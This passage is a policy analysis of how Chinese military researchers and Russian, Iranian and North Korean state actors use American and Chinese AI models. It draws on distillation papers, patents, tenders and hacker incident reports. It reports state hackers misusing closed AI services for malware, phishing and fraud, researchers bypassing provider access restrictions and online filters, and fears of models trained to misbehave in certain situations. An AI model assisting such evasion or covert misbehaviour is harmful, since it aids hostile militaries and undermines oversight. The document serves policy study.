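The clearest military case comes from Unit 96941 of the PLA in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explains a piece of code in one sentence. ChatGPT could do this, but a programmer would have to send the code to an untrusted third party. The unit instead used examples of GPT-3.5's output to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters, small enough to run on its own machines. According to Cheung, the unit found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

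Reuters called Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit without giving a reason. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force all unit numbers that begin with 96. That is a good reason, but the unit's affiliation is unsettled.

The unit's abstract does not support Reuters' additional claim that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. The stated purpose of the work was to avoid sending private code to an outside company, and sending secret code to OpenAI to create training examples would have defeated that purpose. More likely, GPT-3.5 summarised harmless code, and the small model trained on those examples could then summarise the secret code offline.

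The unit may not have needed an OpenAI account. The abstract of its paper follows that of an earlier American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), almost sentence by sentence. The teacher model, the size of the small model and the reported result are also the same. Su and McMillan collected 2.15 million summaries of Java code from GPT-3.5 and trained a small model called Jam on them in 10.5 hours, using one workstation graphics card. Human judges preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 52 percent of the time and Jam's 46 percent. Su and McMillan left out BLEU, one of the measures behind ChatBIT's reported lead, because they considered it outdated.

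Su and McMillan published their training data, so the PLA unit could have repeated the whole study without querying GPT-3.5. If the unit also reused Jam, the small model that Reuters called domestic was American too. An open academic release would then have given the PLA a closed model's skill, and neither OpenAI's access rules nor a restriction on powerful open models would have prevented it.

GPT-3.5 soon became unnecessary for summarizing code. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) describes China's open DeepSeek-Coder as already better than GPT-3.5 on code benchmarks. By October 2025, the best model had only a small lead in summarizing code. In *TREAT* (2025), a set of tests for models that work with code, GPT-5 scored 98.4 percent and Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.0 percent.

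#### Text classification

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, to write artificial training examples for a program that sorts text. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content, which is censorship more than warfare. Haiku was cheap to use and was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models.

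Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. The researchers got Haiku's output anyway.

The original paper is hard to trace from Cheung's account. In his note for this claim, he cites a paper on attacks against military command systems, but the right source is probably a paper on text classification with limited hardware, which he cites in another note.

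#### Drones and naval targets

Two other cases in the review involve vision models. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting even when communications were cut. In early 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a shrunken target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

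These are the most plainly military tasks in the review, but Reuters named no American model in either case. The papers show that PLA researchers can fit a capable model onto small hardware, but they are not evidence that American models added to the PLA's capabilities.

#### Reasoning

Cheung argues that the most valuable capability to acquire is step-by-step reasoning, which is expensive to develop and which American laboratories do best. One of his examples is *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* (knowledge distillation of large language models based on chain of thought), by Li, Pu and colleagues from Xidian University and the same People's Armed Police laboratory that chose GLM for its virtual staff officer. According to Cheung, they had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and used the results to train small models. They aimed to improve general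 reasoning rather than performance on a particular military task.

The GLM paper and the InstructGPT paper appeared in the same journal issue in May 2024 and shared one author, Shen Jianan. The laboratory seems to have chosen models for convenience, using a Chinese one when it needed weights on its own machines and an American one when it only needed good answers to copy.

Civilian researchers do the same on a larger scale. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 further documents, most of them civilian, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. The team did not directly use American open weights, since o1 is a closed model and Qwen2.5-72B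 is an open Chinese one.

### Which tasks needed a frontier model

The table covers the main cases and adds *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法* (a method for recognising names in specialised texts) by Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), two of whom work for an office of China's Central Military Commission. The judgement in the last column covers only the published task, not everything the researchers hoped to do later.

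| Task | Model used | Frontier model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about military matters (ChatBIT) | Llama 13B: American, probably leaked | No |
| Choosing radar-jamming settings in a simulation | Llama 2: American, open | No |
| Controlling simulated troops | Llama 2 70B: American, open | No, but it was unusually large for an open model in 2023 |
| Drafting a march plan after an earthquake | GLM-6B: Chinese, open | No |
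| Summarising software code | GPT-3.5: American, closed, as teacher | No, open models soon did as well |
| Improving small models' reasoning | InstructGPT: American, closed, as teacher | No, OpenAI had introduced it in January 2022 |
| Sorting social media posts | Claude 3 Haiku: American, closed, as source of examples | No |
| Analysing video on a drone | Shrunken vision model, no American model named | No sign of it |
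| Recognising naval targets | Shrunken vision model, no American model named | No sign of it |
| Extracting names from public texts | Small general-purpose language model | No |

None of the language models in the table was the best available when its paper was published. An army that could do a task with GPT-3.5 or Llama 13B can now do it with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, or with a Chinese model small enough for a laptop. For these tasks, releases like Beam and Ergo add very little. A frontier model might still matter for harder work, such as the open-ended planning on which Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat every open model, but no paper in the table attempts such work.

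### How much weight the papers can bear

Cheung estimates that the papers are published one to two years after the work is done, so those from 2024 to 2026 mostly describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. He therefore treats them as a minimum estimate of China's current capabilities. Submission dates show how much the delay varies.

| Paper | Submitted | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
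| Cui and colleagues, on the virtual staff officer | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2 months |
| Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, on a language model for command and control | November 2024 | March 2026 | 16 months |
| Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, on testing military AI | January 2024 | May 2026 | 28 months |

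If a PLA institute submits a paper about Beam in January 2027, it could be published in March 2027 or not until May 2029, so the lack of such papers today is not evidence that the PLA is ignoring Beam.

The delay also makes the PLA look more dependent on American models than it probably is. In 2023 most of the best open models were American, so even a researcher with no preference would often have chosen Llama. Today Chinese models top the rankings. The papers of 2027 and 2028 will be more informative. If those papers show military researchers still fine-tuning American open models when stronger Chinese ones are free, the American models must offer something the rankings don't measure.

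Because of secrecy, the published papers could understate or overstate the use of American models. Cheung thinks they are probably a small part of the distillation work. Chinese authors have a strong reason to hide which American models they distill, because naming them contradicts Beijing's story of technological self-reliance. But the unpublished work may rely on Chinese models that their developers have shared only with the military. It is unclear from the papers which is more common.

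Reuters and Cheung were looking for distillation and found it in dozens of papers, but nobody has counted how many military AI papers use American models, Chinese models or neither, so the share that use American models is unknown. Cheung notes that most of the distillation research for public security seems to use Chinese models as teachers, although some of those may have been trained on the outputs of American models.

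These researchers have the usual academic reasons to make their systems sound better than they are. A paper needs a positive result, and comparing a system with a weak model like Vicuna makes one easier to get. Cui and colleagues mention that their system won first place in both tracks of a defence AI contest, one for creative ideas and one for demonstrations of potential. At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that they had little training data, that it was of poor quality, and that the system had only "to some extent" shown the idea to be feasible.

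Most of the work also has little to do with combat. One sample question in the paper by Qiu and colleagues is how many steps a commander usually takes to reach a decision, and the answer begins with analysing the enemy and judging the situation. This is textbook material. Papers like these show that an institute has people who can fine-tune a model, but not that any military unit uses the result. Tenders and patents are better evidence of use. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used both foreign and domestic models to develop intelligence tools.

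All of this evidence is also about China, so it shows nothing about how the armed forces of Russia, Iran or North Korea use American models.

### Demand for American models, open and closed

Advocates of restriction can fairly cite these papers as evidence of demand for American models. Chinese military researchers used them even though their government wants self-reliance, Meta's and OpenAI's terms restricted such use, and Llama was weak in Chinese. Cheung told Pomfret and Pang that ChatBIT and similar papers were the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models for military purposes.

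In the same papers, researchers met that demand with closed models, including GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and Claude 3 Haiku. A rule against publishing weights would not have changed how they got these models' outputs. It might even have pushed the ChatBIT team towards the method of Unit 96941, which used GPT-3.5 to generate examples and then trained a Chinese model on them.

Closed models cannot fully replace open ones, though. A distilled model learns the skills its developer thought to collect examples of, and distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to AsiaOne's November article. Someone who downloads the weights gets everything the model can do, including things he later finds he needs. Open models are also better to distill from. A closed service usually returns only the finished text, but a developer with the weights can see the probability the model gives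 to every possible next word, and a small model trained on those probabilities learns more from each example.

If American companies got much better at stopping distillation, American open models would therefore become more attractive as teachers. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is open too, so a PLA institute can train a small model on its outputs and probabilities without involving an American company. Ergo would be the better teacher only for skills where it outperforms Kimi.

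The army does need weights it can run on its own machines. Even Chinese closed services were a poor fit for military work. When Cui and colleagues put direct military questions to the online models, all of them Chinese, the services' filters sometimes blocked the questions as sensitive. The laboratory solved the problem in 2024 by downloading a Chinese model with six billion parameters.

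## Patents, procurement records and reports of use

A military unit can download a free model without telling anyone. But if it wants servers to run the model, or a contractor to build it into an office network, it usually has to ask for bids, and the PLA publishes many of its unclassified requests. A request shows that somebody has set money aside, but not that a supplier has delivered a working system or that officers use it.

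Patents are weaker evidence than procurement records because an applicant can patent an invention without building it. Haver's June 2025 study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence used both, along with PLA newspaper articles, research papers and contractors' publicity. Most of her sources date from 2023 or later.

### Models named in patents

Haver judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools with models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project that published the open model BLOOM. She made the same judgement about Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tsinghua University and Alibaba. On the US intelligence scale she follows, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent. The table lists most of the patent applications behind the judgement.

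| Filed | Applicant | Task | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy | Making videos to influence an adversary | Sora |
| June 2024 | War Research Institute, Academy of Military Sciences | Turning online news into data on political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Systems Engineering Institute, Academy of Military Sciences | Summarising public information | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Gopher, Chinchilla, Sparrow, ChatGLM-6B, ERNIE Bot, Qwen-VL and others |
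| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy | Supporting every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | Military Science Information Research Center, Academy of Military Sciences | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

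The Ordnance Academy, which belongs to the arms manufacturer NORINCO, has the most ambitious plan. Its engineers would gather agents' reports, intercepted signals, satellite pictures, public information and technical data on weapons, and sort them into nine datasets. Military specialists would check the examples, and the engineers would use them to fine-tune ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua. The academy claims the fine-tuned model could help with everything from deciding what intelligence to collect to judging whether the finished intelligence was accurate.

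A model's name in a patent application is poor evidence that the applicant ran the model. Google DeepMind never released Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow to the public, so the Systems Engineering Institute almost certainly took those names from published papers. OpenAI first released Sora to the public in December 2024, eight months after the Ordnance Academy applied for a patent on using it. Applicants often list every model that might work to broaden a patent.

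The satellite application is better evidence of real work with American weights, because it repeatedly names two particular versions of Llama. A user asks for information about an area, and the system works out which satellite data it needs, prepares them and analyses the target. Llama 2 cannot read images, so it presumably plans the steps while other programs process the images. The university could have used a Chinese model instead, since DeepSeek had published a coding model of about the same size in November 2023, almost a year before the university filed.

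### The move to DeepSeek

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records, but only three likely purchases for intelligence work and another fifteen plausible but unconfirmed ones. In one of the three, a military or defence-industry buyer wanted a large model to analyse news sites and social media, answer questions and write reports. In another, a buyer, probably part of the PLA, wanted early warning of disease outbreaks from online data.

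The third case is the only one with an apparent link to an American model. In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC asked for a data-processing tool with an "OpenAI interface". Haver concluded that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but it may have meant only the format in which OpenAI's service accepts requests. Many other developers, including DeepSeek, accept the same format so that customers can switch models without rewriting their software.

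DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and the earliest military tender Haver found that names the company dates from February. By late May she had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, far more than to Qwen or ChatGLM. PLA buyers evidently start asking for a new model within weeks, while a research paper about it can take two years to appear.

Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025) and by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. According to the NDTV version, a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

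The last row of the table covers five notices from the two House committees' November 2026 report, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Source | Period | DeepSeek | Qwen | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | February to late May 2025 | More than 150 references, including repeats | Far fewer | Far fewer for ChatGLM |
| Reuters | 2025, to October | 12 tenders | 1 tender | – |
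| Cheung and Lau | About six months to October 2025 | Dozens of documents | – | – |
| House committees, five notices | October 2024 to July 2026 | 4 | 3 | GLM 1, Kimi 1, MiniMax 1 |

These counts cannot be added together because the studies overlap. Haver's count also includes several references to the same document. The House committees chose the notices in the last row as illustrations, so that row does not show market shares.

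The numbers are small for an organisation of the PLA's size. Cheung and Lau note that the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected a larger set of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They did not count requests by technique, since many were too vague or involved several techniques. Most requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The researchers could not tell which requests had led to working systems.

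### What the units want the models to do

McFaul and Bresnick's later analysis of tenders, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gives examples of what PLA units wanted from DeepSeek. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system that would translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack".

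The House committees also list more recent cases. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all of which had to work on an internal network with no internet access. A July 2 notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors write and check medical records.

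On July 10 a buyer specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui Province, so the PLA may have put one project out to tender twice. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

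In an annex to the House report, the committees found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is thought to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The report's table of contents lists a separate classified annex, so the committees may have more evidence than they published.

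If such a channel exists, comparing American open models with Chinese open models understates what the PLA already has. The bureau might get models before publication, versions without safeguards, or help from the engineers who built them. An American release would then add even less to the PLA's capabilities. But a few visits are weak evidence for any of this, and Zhipu also has ordinary reasons to meet government customers.

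### Sellers and enthusiasts

Haver did not check the technical claims in her sources, and she warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work. DataExa, a contractor that lists PLA theatre commands among its clients, claims that its Tianji military model supports more than 70 kinds of military task. In October 2023 the company said it had built Tianji on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A video from the following month indicates that the intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, so Llama may have contributed little to the finished product.

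Another contractor, TRS, reports supplying an intelligence model to the PLA's National Defense University, the National University of Defense Technology and several defence departments. In 2024, TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as the base for its own, and it added R1 in 2025. Its whole business in intelligence from public sources brought in only about $3.4 million in 2024, including work unrelated to language models.

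Many suppliers are new to military work. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found that close to three-quarters of 338 entities that had won AI-related PLA contracts were nontraditional vendors. According to Cheung and Lau, one of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company that sells servers built mostly around Huawei chips. Chinese military buyers have barred 100 Trust for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials.

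PLA researchers can be unreliable about DeepSeek too. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite gives the model's size as about an eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Cheung and Lau also report that experts at an army artillery academy considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. Both models have 671 billion parameters, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Anyone who tried to put V3 on a small unmanned vehicle would soon find that it is no smaller than R1, so the recommendation probably did not come from a field test.

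Other researchers in the same literature are more sceptical. They report inconsistent delays, tests with too few samples, and risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Some worry that open-source components could expose code or leak data.

### What an army needs besides weights

#### Chips

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which require an American licence for export to China. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the laboratory wanted to use them with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Both models were free to download, but the laboratory needed a supplier willing to find the chips.

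Sixteen H100s are far more than it takes to run either model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold it. Sixteen have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the full R1. The laboratory may have wanted to fine-tune its models or run many simulations at once, and more chips may be more useful for that than slightly better weights.

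McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit instead sought to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Chips also matter when Chinese companies train the models that the PLA later uses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter that Nvidia's technical support had enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier.

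#### Data

A general model contains little information about an army's own radars, codes or plans. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences complained that they had too little suitable text for training intelligence models and that state secrets were difficult to use. The Ordnance Academy's nine datasets would address the problem, but an American company that publishes weights doesn't supply such data. Somebody else has to collect the secret material, get permission to combine it and pay specialists to check it.

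#### Integration and trust

An officer also needs a system that connects the model to maps, sensor feeds and message traffic, works without the internet, and shows each user only what they are cleared to see. Much of what PLA units request from contractors is this kind of work. The unit then has to find out which of the model's answers it can rely on. Haver expects the result to depend on how well the PLA assesses its own experiments. A unit that overrates its model could end up with worse intelligence than before.

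Finally, commanders have to trust the supplier. Researchers at China's national police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Officers might also fear that an American developer had trained a model to behave badly in certain situations, which is difficult to rule out by testing. This gives Chinese models an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure. But Haver points out that a model trained to follow the party line may reinforce Chinese analysts' biases.

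#### When weights are scarce

A buyer who will accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, like the one who wanted help with medical records, already has enough weights to choose from. Weights can be scarce when an army has the chips, data and staff for a task but no available model is good enough, or when it has very little hardware and the only good model that fits on it is American. The published tenders contain no clear example of either case, though a unit with such a problem might not describe it in public.

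### Whether purchases prove that uplift is low

The tenders could mean that Chinese models are as good as American ones for PLA work, but buyers also have political reasons to choose them. Beijing wants "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and many tenders in the CSET collection require domestic products.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of 100 tenders would name Chinese models if these were as good as American ones, and that 95 would if American models were clearly better. A tender naming a Chinese model would then hardly help an analyst decide which was true, because it is only about 3 percent more likely if the models are equally good. Hundreds more tenders written under the same rules would not help much either.

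The requests for chips are more informative. The PLA, under the same pressure to buy Chinese, openly asks for Nvidia products, including ones that it cannot legally import. Its buyers evidently set aside the political preference for Chinese products when a foreign one is sufficiently better. They do not seem to have done so for American language models, which suggests that they find the Chinese ones good enough. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and Haver reports no rush of tenders for it like the one for DeepSeek seven months later.

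One weakness of this comparison is that a unit needs a supplier to get an H100 but can download Amazon's Ergo or Reflection's Beam without asking for bids. It could even buy servers for DeepSeek and run Ergo on them. The PLA may therefore use American weights more than the tenders show.

American weights can also appear in these records under a Chinese name. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the H100 request is probably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. If so, a PLA laboratory that appeared to choose two Chinese models was planning to use American weights for one of them, and a count by brand would wrongly list both as Chinese.

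Even so, Llama added little in this case. DeepSeek had given the same training to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The Llama and Qwen versions scored within about three points of each other on four standard tests of mathematics, science and coding. The Qwen version did better on one test and needed less than half the memory. The laboratory's "Qwen-32B" may have been this version.

Distillation from closed models probably accounts for more of the American contribution than open-weight models do. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). All four model families in the PLA's May 2026 project come from companies the agencies named.

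As long as political rules keep PLA units from using American models, releasing one gives those units no direct benefit, however good it is. The PLA could store American weights in case the rules change in a war, but the stored models would go out of date within months, while Chinese companies kept supplying newer ones.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Tenders provide much less information about the other three countries. The evidence comes mainly from companies that caught state-backed hackers using their services and from Ukrainian investigators. OpenAI and Microsoft published their findings in February 2024, and Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* in January 2025. Anthropic reported cases in August and November 2025, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a Russian case in July 2025.

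| Users | Model | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence | OpenAI's models (American, closed) | Research on satellite communications and radar | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Chinese, open) | Writing commands for malicious software | CERT-UA |
| A group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | OpenAI's models (American, closed) | Programming help and deceptive emails | OpenAI and Microsoft |
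| Several Iranian state-backed groups | Gemini (American, closed) | Research on defence organisations, and writing | Google |
| A North Korean espionage group | OpenAI's models (American, closed) | Finding experts on Asian defence and writing to them | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| North Korean workers posing as foreigners | Claude (American, closed) | Getting and keeping remote jobs to earn money for the government | Anthropic |

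None of these cases involves an American open-weight model. The hackers used closed American services when they could get access, and the only open model in the table is Chinese. The APT28 cases are the most instructive because the same group used a closed American model in one and Qwen, the open Chinese model, in the other, though CERT-UA attributed the Qwen case to APT28 with moderate confidence.

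APT28's software sent requests to a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, an American company that could have cut off access. The task was simple enough for a programmer to have done in advance, so the group did not need a particularly good model. Several American open models could also have done it, but Russia would have lost nothing if those models had not existed.

These reports have a large gap because they miss any model that an intelligence service runs on its own computers. CERT-UA could identify Qwen because the malicious software requested it by name from a hosting service. Google found little Russian use of Gemini and suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western services to escape monitoring, perhaps by running models themselves. If they are running their own models, outsiders do not know whether those models are American or Chinese.

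Investigators face the same problem with Chinese hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see this because the group used its service. A year later, American officials believed that intruders had used an AI framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). Knowing the framework is not enough to estimate uplift, because attackers can usually connect such tools to different models.

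OpenAI concluded in 2024 that its models gave the hackers only limited help beyond ordinary tools. That finding is out of date because both closed and open models have become far better at cyber operations. A Russian or Iranian group that loses access to an American service can now switch to GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits.

The incident reports are also almost entirely about hacking, propaganda and fraud, so they do not show what Russian staff officers use to write orders or what Iranian analysts use to read intercepts. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can recover such hardware from a wreck, but they may not be able to tell which published model, if any, its software came from.

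## Official reviews and expert assessments

Nobody outside Russia, Iran and North Korea knows how many American models their armed forces run, and the evidence on China is patchy, so officials and analysts have had to rely partly on judgement. The fullest official assessment is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and recommend a policy. NTIA invited comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report in July.

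NTIA drew mainly on those comments and on published research, so its report summarizes what others knew and believed in 2024, with little new measurement. The executive order also limited the report to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out anything below 10 billion. This cutoff excludes some of the models in Chinese military papers and patents, such as GLM-6B and Llama 2 7B. NTIA recognized the problem, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which fell below the cutoff, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

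### NTIA's advice and its conditions

NTIA wrote that countries of concern could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". They could save on training and need fewer of the chips that the US government was trying to deny them. They might also coordinate, with each country building a different specialised model on American weights. NTIA could not estimate the size of the effect, but expected it to depend on the country and its own research capabilities.

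It considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, because the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Restrictions could also hamper safety research and drive investment and talent abroad, and the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights.

Under NTIA's plan, officials would choose specific risks, set indicators and thresholds for each, and prepare responses in advance. They would test closed models in particular, because open models tend to gain the same capabilities later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

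Before restricting weights, officials would need significant evidence and a legal and constitutional analysis. A risk would have to cross its threshold, and the added risks of open weights would have to "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. The government could then ban public distribution of a model altogether, allow access only through a hosted service, or give the weights only to approved users. Any restriction would work much better if other countries adopted similar ones.

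NTIA's worked example concerns a domestic attacker who uses a model to build a weapon. An equivalent example for the PLA might track how far the best American open model leads the best Chinese one at planning operations. A lead of five points on an agreed test could trigger a delayed release. Llama 4 Maverick, which planned worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 on WARBENCH, would have fallen well short of that threshold.

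BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, later reached a similar view when it exempted published weights from a rule on model exports. It wrote that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Both agencies were assessing the models available at the time, so their conclusions may not apply to much stronger ones.

NTIA itself pointed out that if the government waits for evidence strong enough to justify a restriction, that evidence might arise only after somebody has built or released the dangerous model. Tests of closed models can give earlier warning, but the warning helps only if it leaves the government enough time to act.

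### What has changed since 2024

NTIA assumed that the United States led in open models when it raised its concern about rival militaries. China has since taken the lead, so the military risk NTIA described is smaller, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their models.

The concern about chips has also changed, because Chinese laboratories now train strong models of their own despite the chip controls. They still lack computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who say the shortage leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. Yet one Chinese open model is about three months behind the closed frontier. These figures are hard to reconcile unless efficient training and distillation make up most of the difference. If they do, American open weights are no longer the main way around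 the controls.

Governments have little time to act before open models match closed ones. NTIA expected this to take "months or years". *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), one of the 332 submissions, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. They may have done so for American open models, since Amazon's Ergo was further behind at its release than Llama 3.1 405B had been. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about two months behind. A government that needs a year to write a rule will be too late when the lag is that short, and an American rule would not bind Moonshot.

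NTIA's view of cyber risk is also out of date. It thought AI might merely continue existing trends in hacking and that the biggest near-term help to attackers might be in phishing and other deception, but GLM-5.3 now builds complete exploits.

NTIA hoped that allies and developing countries would build on American open models and use fewer Chinese ones. But American companies now have to win users back from Chinese open-weight models, which were widely adopted around the world by December 2025, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

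### Surveillance and targeting

*Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, is about armies rather than the terrorists and criminals who feature in much of the debate about dangerous model weights. The three writers think policymakers have worried too much about hypothetical AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons and too little about surveillance and targeting, for which armies already use AI.

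Developers train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. A hostile army could use such a model to draw conclusions about particular people and decide whom to watch or attack. The paper's main precedents are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to help select targets in Gaza, where many civilians died as a result.

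Khlaaf and her colleagues make a serious argument about proliferation, but it does not support withholding model weights. They call the claim that limiting the release of weights protects national security "unsubstantiated", because attackers can extract training data from a closed model by querying it. They would rather keep personal data out of training and extend export limits on such data to models trained on it. They also want governments to study whether armed forces could have their own models, built independently of commercial ones.

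There is little evidence that American open-weight models have contributed to rival armies. The paper acknowledges that the three Israeli systems are not foundation models, and its examples of foundation models in military intelligence and targeting are largely products and proposals for the US military. One extraction attack it cites recovered only part of a production language model, which an army could not fine-tune or run offline. Open weights therefore still give an army capabilities that queries do not. But Chinese developers also train on web data, so Kimi and GLM probably contain much of the same personal information as American models.

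### Withholding only the most capable weights

Other advocates of restriction would leave most models unrestricted. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which how much of a model a developer may open depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The main reason for such caution is that developers cannot take a model back once they have published it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI but have largely neglected policies that would reduce its risks.

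CSIS answered this kind of argument in 2024 by noting that the predicted catastrophes had "not yet come into clear view" and that researchers lacked a clear way to compare open models with the alternatives. That reply was fair at the time, but it is weaker now for hacking, where open models have gained abilities that led Anthropic to withhold a closed model. It is still a good reply for most other military tasks, for which nobody has published a proper comparison.

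Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority. He thinks it is irrelevant whether such a model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might go secretly to the PLA. To prevent an authoritarian government from gaining this lead, he would restrict chip sales and stop industrial-scale distillation, but he does not propose limits on American open weights.

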